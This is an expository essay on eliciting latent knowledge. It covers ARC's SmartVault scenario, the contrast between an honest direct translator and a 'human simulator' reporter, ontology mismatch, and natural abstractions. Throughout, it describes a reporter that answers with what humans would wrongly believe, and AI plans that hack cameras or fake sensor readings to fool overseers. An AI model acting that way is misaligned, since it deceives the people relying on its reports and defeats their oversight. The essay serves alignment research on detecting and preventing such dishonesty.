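# What it costs to translate an AI's world model into human concepts

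## Two ways to answer a question, and three kinds of cost

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a trained AI system to report what it has learned about the world, including facts that the people asking cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave it its standard form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

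Any system that forecasts events has a world model, the internal machinery it uses to represent its surroundings and predict what will happen. Training shapes that machinery to forecast accurately, but doesn't require its parts to correspond to the things people talk about, such as diamonds, thieves and cameras. An honest answer to a human question therefore needs some kind of translation. The Alignment Research Center's announcement post, *ARC's first technical report*, placed the core difficulty in learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The cost of that mapping matters because another way to produce answers that people will accept may cost less.

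### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues set the problem in an imaginary building, the SmartVault, whose many sensors and actuators guard a diamond. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but they cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so they hand the controls to an AI. The AI is built around a predictor, a trained model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts the video the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. People judge some of these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good.

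A video can look good while the diamond is gone. A wide enough search over complicated plans may find one that replaces the diamond with a fake, or one that keeps the camera showing an untouched room whatever happens inside. The owners could install more cameras, but they would then be adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. Christiano and colleagues consider that dangerous and would rather ask the AI whether the diamond is still there.

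Asking the predictor a question makes sense only if it has the answer somewhere inside it. The argument for this is that the predictor couldn't correctly forecast what a hacked camera will show unless its computation somehow reflected the hacking. "Knowing" a fact here means roughly that some feature of the computation tracks the fact and the forecasts are better because of it. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, and they manage without one by keeping to straightforward questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", which anyone who understands what happened can answer. They leave aside puzzles such as a diamond whose atoms somebody replaces one by one over many years.

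The reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human language. Developers could attach it to the predictor as a second output and train it on cases where people are sure of the answer, such as footage of a weak AI whose attempts at tampering anyone can spot. They would then hope that it keeps answering correctly once an AI's plans become too clever for people to follow.

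### Two reporters with the same score

To see what such a reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each has a probability that depends on some of the others. They reason by fixing the variables they have observed and working out the likely values of the rest. The human's network has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". Instead of a variable for the diamond's location, the predictor's network may have one for each point (x, y, z) in space, whose value represents what is there.

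A direct translator, the honest reporter, searches those points for the diamond, checks which of the human options its coordinates fall under, and answers accordingly. It applies a function called the correspondence map, written *c*, which maps states of the predictor's world model to states of the human world model.

A human simulator discards nearly everything the predictor has worked out. It keeps only the evidence a person would have, which is the early footage, the actions and the predicted video. It then computes what a person would conclude from that evidence and gives that conclusion as its answer, whether or not it is true.

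The two ways of answering give different answers when the evidence is misleading. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's review of 197 proposals submitted to a contest on the problem, compares a world in which the diamond is safe with one in which a thief has taken it but the camera still shows it in place. The question in both is whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
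|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and hacks the camera | Diamond on the pedestal | No | Yes |

Training would separate the two reporters if it included cases like the one in the lower row with correct labels. But people supply the labels, and a person who watches that video will wrongly label it "yes". Where people can label correctly, the footage and the actions contain enough information to determine the answer, so a reporter that infers what a person would infer is also correct. Both reporters therefore get a perfect score on these cases. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher, because it reproduces those mistakes and the translator contradicts them.

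Harder data helps less than one might expect. Suppose a person operates the vault, tampers with it in ways that would fool an onlooker, and labels the footage using their knowledge of what they did. A reporter that imitates a casual onlooker will now lose points, but one that checks the footage for every trick people know will not, because the operator's tricks also came from human knowledge. This second reporter would still miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human understands, and a very capable AI might find such an attack.

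Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a general result of this kind in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They show that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is never wrong. The theorem does not show that honesty is unlikely.

Something other than the score must then determine which reporter training produces. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors, may itself favour one of them. Developers can also add a regulariser, a penalty that favours some solutions over others with equal scores. A penalty on complexity would favour the simpler reporter, and a penalty on computation would favour the faster one. The reporters' relative complexity and computation may therefore decide which one a developer ends up with, provided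 that real training responds to these differences.

### How concepts can fail to match

A world model's ontology is the set of basic concepts, or variables, that make it up. An ontology mismatch is a difference between the predictor's ontology and the human one. In an earlier post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano imagined a mild mismatch in which an AI's taxonomy of plants has no category for trees, so a question about how many trees are in the garden needs some translation before they can be counted. ARC's report lists three more serious kinds.

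In the textbook case, the AI's model works at a lower level than ours. People think in terms of solid objects and fluids, while the AI's variables describe atoms, or fields that change from moment to moment. Nothing in those variables corresponds neatly to "the chair I was sitting on a minute ago", but there is still a right answer to whether this is the same chair. The answer is yes if the chair has stayed where it was, but if somebody has swapped in a lookalike, it would be plainly wrong to say that nothing has happened to the chair. Christiano and colleagues use such cases because they are easy to reason about. They do not think a deep mismatch over physics is very likely, and they suspect that if one did arise, a suitable regulariser would pick out the translation fairly easily.

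The AI's model could also work at a higher level. For example, a system might make long-range forecasts from regularities in how ideas spread through societies, with no variable for what an individual believes or wants. It should still forecast quite well what individuals will say, so answers about individuals would be easy to produce. The danger is that the reporter would produce them by simulating human judgment, whereas an honest reporter would derive the facts about individuals from the social regularities.

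The three authors worry most, by a wide margin, about a messy mismatch, where the AI's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours. Rules of thumb about how to reason might be mixed with beliefs about the world, or a mass of correlations might capture something real without forming a hierarchy of concepts that a person would recognise. Their evidence in 2021 was that researchers looking inside large language models could recognise some structures but could make no sense of many others. This evidence is weak, since an unrecognised structure may be alien or may just not have been studied enough. The authors acknowledge this, and they think it plausible that the models work mostly with human concepts.

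### What "expensive" can mean

A reporter can have a high cost in at least three ways, and one with a low cost in one way may have a prohibitively high cost in another.

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify the reporter. A translator would be long to write out but quick to use, like a telephone directory, if "diamond" corresponded to thousands of special cases among the predictor's variables and the reporter had to store each one.

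Running cost is the computation a reporter needs to answer a question. The laws that govern a gas fit on a page, but no computer could use them to track every molecule in a room. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center asked contestants to allow for predictors of this type, which have a short description but require an enormous amount of computation. If the predictor has ten trillion variables and a question involves a large share of them, answering is slow even when the work on each variable is trivial.

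Search cost is the data and computation needed to find the right reporter in training. It can be high even when the reporter itself is simple, just as a safe's combination takes seconds to dial but may take all night to find. Christiano and colleagues imagine aliens handing us the program that simulates our universe. Discovering its rules unaided might have taken us tens of thousands of years. Given the program, we might need only a few years to work out which parts of it correspond to tables and chairs, and the match might be obvious once we had it. A few years is still a long search for a translation that could turn out to be short and fast. ARC wants a solution that adds only a little to the computation of training the predictor, so a translator that takes too long to find would not qualify.

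The direct translator initially seems to have a shorter description and need less computation than the human simulator. It only has to specify how each human concept appears among the predictor's variables, and it can reuse the predictor's reasoning. The human simulator has to contain an entire human world model and reason through it to answer even one question. The worry is that the direct translator may lose this advantage as predictors become more capable.

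### What the worry needs

The advantage reverses only if the mismatch between AI and human concepts grows with capability, the cost of translation grows with that mismatch, and the cost of imitation stays roughly the same. The cost of imitation would stay roughly the same if it depended only on the human's world model, because that model doesn't grow when someone trains a larger predictor.

Christiano and colleagues describe a miniature world in which a direct translator could need a longer description and more computation than a human simulator. It runs on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks every cell. The imaginary humans see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they talk about objects, such as a thing of size five that drifts diagonally. A direct translator must store the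 exact pattern of cells behind each object and match it cell by cell, so its description length and the computation it needs both grow in proportion to the size of the pattern. A human simulator needs only the rules by which objects behave and a way to check them against the counts. Christiano and colleagues assume that its description length and computation grow more slowly, so with large enough objects it could need less of both. Because they don't derive this slower growth, the example shows how the reversal could happen but not how often to expect it.

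The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for training strategies that would work in the worst case, so it told contestants to assume mismatches as severe as they liked, translation as slow as they liked, and imitation that was always easy. It does not present any of this as a forecast, and said such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

Disagreement about the danger is mostly about which of these conditions hold outside the worst case. People who accept the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different minds studying the same world converge on largely the same concepts, doubt that the mismatch keeps growing. Others expect concepts to become stranger as systems surpass us. One can also accept that the mismatch is wide but deny that translating across it must be costly. Christiano and colleagues see "no obvious upper bound" on how complicated a translator could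 become, although they concede that the physical world is only finitely complex. Christiano had earlier called the whole argument "kind of shaky" in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* and allowed that *c* might turn out to be simple. It is also unsettled whether imitating a human takes little computation. Questions that forced a human simulator into very hard inference would increase the computation it needs, and ARC could not rule out that somebody will find a way to generate them.

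## The worry that imitation stays cheap while translation grows

Whether a human simulator is simpler than a direct translator depends on what each has to contain. Six months before ARC's report, Christiano wrote both as formulas in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, and the formulas make their components easy to compare.

### Two world models and the map between them

Christiano describes a person's world model as *W* = (*S*, *P*, Ω, *O*), which has four parts:

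- *S* is the set of courses of events that the person can conceive of. Each member *s*, a trajectory, lists some objects and how they move over time.
- *P* assigns a probability to each trajectory. It covers how things are likely to start out (cars on roads, fish in the ocean) and how they are likely to change (nearly always in rough agreement with Newton's laws).
- Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos.
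- *O* takes a trajectory and returns the observation that it would produce.

The AI's world model, *W′* = (*S′*, *P′*, Ω, *O′*), has four parts corresponding to those of the person's model, but the two share only Ω, because the person and the AI watch the same video. A trajectory in *S′* might track small pieces of matter that join and separate, while a trajectory in *S* tracks whole objects.

A function called Answer puts beliefs into words. It takes a question and a probability distribution over the person's trajectories. If most of the probability is on trajectories in which a cat walked out a minute ago, the answer to "Is there a cat in the room?" is that there was one but it has probably left. An idealised person who sees the observation ω and hears the question q then answers as follows:

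HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The inner term is ordinary Bayesian updating. The person discards every trajectory that would not have produced ω, keeps the rest in proportion to their prior probabilities, and describes the result. An honest reporter would instead do the updating in the AI's model:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Here the AI works out which of its own trajectories could have produced ω and how likely each one is. The correspondence map *c* maps each trajectory, with its probability, to a human trajectory, and Answer converts the result into words. Both formulas start from the same evidence and end with Answer, but they use different knowledge to interpret it.

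The map *c* discards information. If the AI tracks bacteria and the person only has the idea of being sick, *c* drops the details of which bacteria live where, and Alice's illnesses seem unpredictable to the person. Christiano first expected this loss to be a severe problem. He came to think it is probably tolerable, because events that people can't understand matter only if they have consequences people do understand.

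He also assumes that *W* is rich enough for a correct *c* to exist. Friedl and colleagues need no such map for their impossibility theorem because they assume that the developers and the AI share a set of variables. They leave mismatched ontologies to future work, and ask what an honest answer would be if a question concerned a variable with no counterpart in the AI's model. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't precisely specify what the translating functions should do, or why we should expect such functions to exist. Their intuition is that both models predict well because each corresponds somehow to reality, so a translation should run from the AI's model to reality and from there to the human model. For now, they work with cases where the right translation is obvious.

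### The hacked camera

A reporter can also get from *S′* to *S* without *c*. It can take one of the AI's trajectories, generate the video that this trajectory would produce, and work out what a person would infer from the video:

indirect(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

If we replace *c* in IntendedAnswer with this indirect map, IntendedAnswer becomes identical to HumanAnswer. Every trajectory the AI still considers possible after updating produces the same observation ω, so the indirect map sends all of them to the same distribution, P(s | O(s) = ω). The answer therefore doesn't depend on anything the AI had concluded about which of those trajectories is the true one.

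Christiano's example is a camera in a room that may contain a cat. REAL′ is the AI's trajectory in which the cat is there, and FAKE′ is the one in which someone has hacked the camera to show a video of a cat. The human model has counterparts for both, REAL and FAKE, since people know that cameras can be hacked. The intended map sends REAL′ to REAL and FAKE′ to FAKE. The indirect map also sends REAL′ to REAL, because it generates a cat video from REAL′, and a person who sees that video concludes that there is a cat. But it generates the same video from FAKE′, so it sends FAKE′ to REAL as well.

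Suppose a person thinks beforehand that there is a 1 in 10 chance of a cat in the room and a 1 in a million chance of a flawless fake (both numbers are invented). After seeing the video, they should put the chance of a fake at about 1 in 100,000. The AI may be almost certain of FAKE′ because it knows that this kind of hack leaves traces in the footage that mean nothing to a person. The indirect map still returns 1 in 100,000, because it passes on only the video, not the AI's knowledge of the traces.

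Scoring answers in a way that penalises uncertainty could favour IntendedAnswer over HumanAnswer, which spreads its probability over every world that fits the video. But a reporter could then output whichever distribution people would be expected to score highest after seeing the video, and by construction no other strategy would score better. Christiano considers this strategy about as simple as HumanAnswer, though perhaps slightly slower.

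*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) still treats this problem as a challenge to any safety case based on honesty. In response, it proposes a predictor that people can ask about facts in one wording and about what a person would say in another. This works only for beliefs that the model can express in natural language, so it helps least where the model's variables have no human names.

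### Why the comparison comes down to *c* against *W*

HumanAnswer needs the human model, including its *P* and *O*. Only IntendedAnswer needs *c*, and its formula contains neither *P* nor *O*. Both need Answer, and both are attached to a predictor that already contains *W′*. Once we cancel these shared parts, the difference between their description lengths is the difference between the lengths of *c* and *W*.

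*W* may add very little. A predictor whose videos include people must already model how people think, and an imitating reporter may be able to reuse that model. Christiano's slightly earlier post, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, gives illustrative figures: a trillion bits for the world model, 10,000 for the part that translates honestly and 1,000 for the part that imitates. The imitating part is shorter because it only has to point to the place in the world model that represents the answers people enter into the training data, while the translating part has to contain the rules for describing the world model in human language. On these figures, honest translation takes 9,000 more bits than imitation, or about one part in a hundred million of the world model's size. That difference could still decide between the two reporters if they tie on everything else.

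Christiano and colleagues later stopped relying on the reporter borrowing the predictor's human model. They suppose instead that the reporter builds its own copy, even if this takes more bits. They do so because the argument then applies to any predictor, including one that never has to model a person, and because a method that only prevents borrowing would not stop the reporter from building its own model.

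In the earlier post, Christiano hoped that an honest translation could save as many bits as it adds. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* proposes specifying the translation first and then using it to narrow down what people are like. Training would first specify half of the world model and both answering parts, which takes half a trillion bits plus 11,000. It would then fill in the other half, including the facts about people, on the condition that the two parts agree on the training questions. If people use words correctly in only one in 2^10,000 possible models of them, this condition saves 10,000 bits. The total is then a trillion bits plus 1,000, the same as for imitation alone.

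This saving is less certain when the ontologies are mismatched. Given *W′*, a choice of *c* mostly determines *W*, because one could construct the human model from the AI's model and the map. Specifying *c* is therefore an indirect way of specifying *W*, and it saves bits only if it is an efficient way. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano suspects that it isn't. He imagines people arriving at their world model by searching for simple models that predict well in ordinary situations. In that case, searching through simple models is close to the best way to find *W*, and there is no particular reason to expect choosing maps at random to do as well. This argument relies on an idealised picture of how people learn, and Christiano says that a firmer comparison would need concrete examples of *W*, *W′* and *c*.

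### Description length and the layers between ontologies

Christiano and colleagues expect a complexity penalty to favour the translator when the predictor is small. Developers could widen this advantage by training a separate reporter for a single kind of question, such as which places contain diamonds. A translator for those questions would need to define only a few concepts, but a simulator would still need the whole human model to answer them well.

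With a larger predictor, the translator can get longer while the simulator stays the same length. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room, and the predictor models the world as rigid bodies. The translator must specify which collections of rigid bodies count as people. If the predictor models molecules instead, the translator must also specify which arrangements of molecules make up a rigid body. Atoms would add another layer, and fields one more. If a translator with no intervening layers takes *b* bits, each layer adds *a* bits, and the simulator takes *h* bits, the translator is longer than the simulator once there are more than (*h* − *b*)/*a* layers.

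In the formula, the translator becomes longer than the simulator only if there are enough layers, and Christiano and colleagues concede that the number of layers in physics is limited. How much each layer lengthens the translator is also uncertain. A general rule that atoms bonded together form a molecule covers every molecule, while a concept full of exceptions needs an entry for each one. Christiano and colleagues reply that other kinds of mismatch could also lengthen the translator, and that existing deep learning models look complex enough internally for translation to be quite complex already, but they measure neither.

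### Running cost and the inference already done

A penalty on computation also favours the translator at first, but the translator could lose this advantage if almost every question involved a large share of a predictor's 10^13 nodes. If the simulator needed a fixed amount of computation per question, it would again use less than the translator once the predictor was large enough.

Christiano and colleagues think this conclusion is premature, because a simulator that does its best at inference does not use a fixed amount of computation. Exact inference about the real world is beyond any computer, so extra computation can keep improving the simulator's answers. A translator can save computation by reusing inference that the predictor has already done, and this saving may grow along with the predictor. The saving in description length cannot keep growing in this way, because leaving out the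 human model saves at most the length of that model.

They counter that the simulator only has to match the training labels, which may require only easy inference. If that inference is easy enough to do exactly, the resources the simulator needs are constant again. Some inference problems are hard. For example, a person who sees only an encrypted message has no practical way to recover the original text, even though a labeller who wrote and encrypted it would know the answer. But the predictor may also be unable to recover the text, in which case the translator fails on the same question and has no advantage over the simulator.

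A useful training question would therefore have to be hard to infer from the evidence even though the predictor has the answer. Direct translation would also have to save more time than any other change to the simulator. Nobody knew how to construct such questions, but the authors say that this counterexample leaves "much more hope" than their earlier ones. They would also accept a weaker result, in which the fastest reporter isn't honest but uses direct translation as one of its shortcuts. That reporter would at least contain the translation, which they think would address the hardest part of the problem.

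### A case small enough to write out

The Game of Life example comes from an appendix in which Christiano and colleagues spell out the rules and the objects. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The predictor knows these rules. It considers all the histories of the grid that obey them, discards those that conflict with the observed cell counts, and makes its forecasts from the rest. The imaginary people see only block totals, which they explain by means of seven kinds of object:

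| Object | Size | Behaviour | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Any collision between two objects |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active turns into it on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active decays into it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active decays into it on 3% of steps |
| C | 6–8 | Flickers between sizes | Active decays into it on 1% of steps |
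| D | 5 | Moves diagonally | Active emits it on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves along rows or columns, twice as fast as D | Active emits it on 0.1% of steps |

They use "active" and "stable" as catch-all categories for whatever confuses them. With this table they can reason quite well. For instance, they can work out that a D at (4, 10) at step 30 will be at (5, 11) at step 34.

For simplicity, the appendix covers only questions about how likely a place is to contain a given object at a given time. The translator looks up the cell pattern for that object, searches each of the predictor's possible histories for the pattern at that place and time, and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it. The simulator turns each history into cell totals, infers which objects a person would believe in after seeing those totals, and adds up the probabilities of that object.

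The paper assumes that the other steps are short, so the remaining comparison is between the translator's list of patterns and the simulator's rules of behaviour. The rules may grow more slowly than the patterns, since a spaceship of ten thousand cells might still need only one line in the simulator's table of rules, giving its size and speed. For computation at run time, the paper assumes that people's view becomes coarser as the objects become larger, so the work of checking totals grows more slowly than the number of cells.

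For the lettered objects in the table, the translator probably has the shorter description, because patterns of 3 to 13 cells take little space to store. The simulator's description would be shorter only if the objects were far larger and their patterns had no regularity that the translator could use to compress them.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier post that came out of a week's work with Christiano, includes a deception, which the appendix does not. It also gives people an even coarser view. They see a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, each showing the number of live cells in a region 10^7 cells on a side, with a new frame every 10^8 steps. They recognise still life, churning "soup" and small moving patterns called gliders. To protect one important glider, they surround its path with thick walls of still life. An adversary then converts part of a wall into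 soup that regulates its own cell count, so every frame shows the same total as an intact wall would. HumanAnswer returns "still life", while the intended answer is "soup". The post estimates that answering from the observations takes "a very small number of additional bits" beyond the two world models, which the system has to learn anyway.

### Whether the cost of imitation is really fixed

The argument so far has treated the human model as fixed, but developers could change it. HumanAnswer has to contain *O*, so a more complicated way of gathering observations makes HumanAnswer more complex too. Christiano considered letting AI helpers design increasingly ingenious sensors. If the helpers were as complex as the AI in training, the observation process might become complex enough for IntendedAnswer to be the simpler of the two. He had doubts, because even a very capable helper might only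 be able to build smaller and smaller cameras, and a reporter might predict the helpers' behavior by using itself as a model of them. He guessed that the honest reporter would gain only a modest, constant advantage unless the sensors became impossible to fool.

The labellers could also learn more. If AI assistants helped people do science faster, a simulator would have to contain the best model of the world that people could reach with that help. Christiano and colleagues answer that the predictor may still learn more than the labellers, because science and gradient descent may not acquire the same knowledge from the same amount of computation. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, with a system that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Training the second system might well take much more computation.

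People could go further and adopt whichever model predicts best. In the worst case, that model would have no variables for "diamond" or "robber", and it would be unclear how people could use it to label anything except the observations themselves. The worry can therefore still hold if imitation becomes somewhat harder, as long as the difficulty of translation grows faster.

### Ways in which *c* might be simple

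Christiano's list of possible ways out includes several in which *c* takes few bits after all. In one, *c* offsets the bits it takes by constraining *W*, as in the scheme with two answering parts. In another, once *W* and *W′* are both fixed, so few maps would make them agree that singling out the right one takes few bits. Christiano found this "a bit implausible".

One natural test of agreement is whether translating a state and then letting time pass gives the same result as letting time pass and then translating. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* describes two problems with this test. A map that sends every state to the empty grid passes perfectly, since an empty grid stays empty. The correct map can also do badly. People who have never heard of glider guns, patterns that keep producing gliders, will mistake one for soup. Their model assigns almost no probability to a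 billion gliders emerging from soup, but an honest translation would have to report the gliders anyway.

Christiano also hoped to use the strange jumps that the indirect map makes. It sends FAKE′ to REAL, but sends a nearly identical state, in which the hack is just visible, to somewhere close to FAKE. The Alignment Research Center later pointed out that a predictor might store its beliefs as sentences, in which case inserting "not" would change the predictor's state only slightly but greatly change the world it describes.

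Other possibilities depend on the form of *c*. Because *c* maps into a set of trajectories that people understand, it may be possible to write some of it in a form that people can read and judge. Christiano did not see how to turn these ideas into an algorithm. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) works out the case where the map is linear. Its formal model represents each trajectory by the strengths of its features. A linear translation computes each human feature as a weighted sum of the AI's features, so it needs only one weight for each pairing of an AI feature with a human feature. If the trajectories people understand are varied enough, their judgments about those trajectories also determine the translation for all the others. This result depends on assuming linearity and gives no reason to expect that real models satisfy the assumption.

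### Why a possible case is enough for ARC

Each of these possibilities would satisfy Christiano and colleagues only if it held for every predictor that training might produce. They describe their research as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which that strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder can reply that the situation is inconsistent or that the strategy would work in it, but not that the situation is improbable. A single coherent case of a huge predictor and a comparatively simple human model is therefore enough to defeat a penalty on complexity.

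This standard is meant to guard against methods that work for human-level AI but could break down soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. It also lets researchers reject many ideas without running experiments. The Alignment Research Center rejected some entries to its contest by arguing that if a human simulator is much simpler and faster than a translator, then so is a simulator that disguises what it is doing. The difference in simplicity and speed is an assumption of this argument.

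Christiano and colleagues said the mismatch might account for 50% of the remaining difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge, or only 5%.

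## The hope that capable minds share concepts

Ontology mismatch would cause little trouble if all systems that predict the world well developed roughly the same concepts, because a translator could then match one system's concepts to another's almost one to one. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has built a research programme on this possibility, known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction is a summary of a system that leaves out most of the details and keeps what helps predict things elsewhere.

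### What the hypothesis claims

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divided it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system itself holds the information that matters far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: minds of many different designs learn and use roughly the same summaries.

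He treated abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions, and convergence as a mathematical one.

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth uses a water bottle as an example. It contains something like a mole of particles, or about 6 × 10²³, but six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation, plus a few more if it has a hinged lid.

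On his account, such summaries exist because most information about a thing doesn't travel far. Each time billiard balls collide, any error in an estimate of their paths roughly doubles. After thirty collisions, an error of one nanometre would grow to about a metre, and nobody could say where on the table a ball was. But if the collisions lose no energy, an observer who measured the balls' total energy at the start would still know it.

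Wentworth's telephone theorem generalises this. Suppose a series of nested shells surrounds some part of the world, so that any influence on the outside has to pass through every shell. No shell can hold more information about the centre than the shell inside it, so only information that passes from shell to shell with almost no loss lasts over a long distance.

Most details of an object have little effect at a distance, which ought to push different systems towards the same summaries of it. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. It has no use for the movement of each hair, whose effects are lost in noise before they reach the mouse. A robot built to film the cat would have a different goal but need much the same summary. The less information a system can keep from its observations to make predictions, the more it gains by keeping only what still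 matters at a distance.

Accurate prediction alone doesn't force a system to work this way. Wentworth points out that a system could encrypt its inputs, compute with what looks like noise, and decrypt the result, and still perform just as well. In 2022 he expected training to avoid such schemes because it favours solutions that still work after small changes to the system's parameters or its data, but his mathematics did not yet cover which kinds of agent would converge.

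### Learning a word from one example

Children provide some everyday evidence. A baby who sees an apple once or twice and hears the word "apple" soon knows what the word means. The baby would need far more examples if it had to choose among all possible rules for sorting images into apples and everything else. If an image contains a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible images. A rule labels each one yes or no, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) rules. Each labelled example can be expected to rule out at most about half of the remaining rules, so the baby would need about 2^1,000,000 examples.

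Children can learn a word from one or two examples, so they must already have a short list of things it could plausibly mean. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) concludes that children narrow down the possible meanings almost entirely before they hear the word.

The argument shows that a learner needs strong expectations about what a concept can be. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a baby and its parents have similar brains, and the expectations they share could come from those brains instead of from the world. For AI, Wentworth and Lorell rely on other evidence, including signs that separately trained networks converge on similar internal representations.

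If a predictor has the same short list, its translator can be short too. The translator only has to identify which of the predictor's existing concepts is the apple, without defining an apple in terms of pixels or atoms. If the predictor had a million concepts, picking one would take about 20 bits, so a vocabulary of 10,000 words would take about 200,000 bits (the numbers of concepts and words are invented).

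Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, expects that if the hypothesis is right, most human concepts have a faithful translation into a strong AI's ontology that "isn't super-long". If the hypothesis is badly wrong, a faithful translation might be too long to fit inside the system. He gives about a 10–20% chance that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects an AI's concepts to be fundamentally alien to ours, is basically right.

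The hypothesis allows for human concepts that aren't natural. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Wentworth for AXRP, raised the case of whales, which people once classed as fish. Wentworth answered that words refer to clusters of similar things, and that some things lie at the edge of a cluster. A whale is near the edge of the fish cluster for someone who studies body shapes, but a biologist who studies genomes or metabolism will find it more useful to call it a mammal. Wentworth would suspect that a word had no natural concept behind it if people who used it kept confusing one another.

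On this answer, the choice of cluster depends partly on what one is studying, so a system with unfamiliar purposes might rely on clusters people seldom use. Wentworth also conceded that his framework could not handle mathematical concepts such as groups and fields, although they seem very natural.

### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and David Lorell have turned part of the hypothesis into theorems. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. Alice can stand for a person and Bob for an AI.

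Alice and Bob each have a model of two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two regions of space or one region at two times. They assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂. Each uses a latent variable, a quantity that neither of them observes directly, to explain what they observe. Alice's latent, A, and Bob's latent, B, may be completely different.

Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent A is a function of Bob's latent B, whatever latent Bob uses. If it is, anyone who knows the value of B can in principle work out the value of A. This function would be the part of the correspondence map *c* that covers Alice's concept.

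The answer depends on two conditions. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we fix the value of the latent. For Bob's latent, this is

P(X₁, X₂ | B) = P(X₁ | B) × P(X₂ | B)

The rolls of a die with an unknown bias carry information about one another, because a run of sixes suggests that more sixes will follow. Once someone knows the bias, earlier rolls don't help them predict later ones. This property of the bias is called mediation, and Wentworth and Lorell require it of both agents' latents because a good model should explain why the things it covers vary together.

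Redundancy means that each part of the world alone determines the latent, so A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. For example, a bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of a photograph of the bicycle, because any one patch reveals the colour. A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

The central theorem is that a mediator determines anything redundant. When the conditions hold exactly, the proof takes only a few steps:

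1. Suppose that B is a mediator and A is redundant, and fix B at some value.
2. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are both equal to A, so A is independent of itself.
4. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value. Fixing B has therefore fixed A, which means that A is a function of B.

If Alice's latent is natural, then it is redundant, and Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption. The theorem therefore guarantees the translation. Bob's latent does not have to be natural and can contain any amount of further detail.

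Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is fixed, it can't vary with X₂. He can use X₂ for the same reason. If Alice's latent has to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. A latent that isn't natural may still have a translation from a particular Bob's model, but Alice can't count on one without knowing more about him.

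When both latents are natural, each determines the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept under different labels. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains its information. A system that predicts X₂ from X₁ through a narrow channel therefore sends the least if it sends the natural latent. A natural latent is also the largest redundant quantity, so systems that have to keep working when some of their inputs fail should tend to track it. Wentworth and Lorell present the arguments from bandwidth and from failing inputs as intuitions about trained systems, and their theorems do not cover how systems learn.

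### A gas and a coin

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. The observables are the exact states of separate chunks of the gas, each with a great many molecules. Any one chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is very nearly redundant. Given the temperature, the molecules' chaotic motion makes the detailed states of well-separated chunks almost independent, so temperature is also very nearly a mediator. It is therefore an approximate natural latent.

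Suppose Alice thinks in terms of temperature while Bob tracks molecules. If Bob's latent explains how the chunks of gas vary together, it must almost determine the temperature. The translation is simple here because the temperature of an ideal gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Alice has no such guarantee for the position of a particular molecule, because it can't be inferred from distant chunks.

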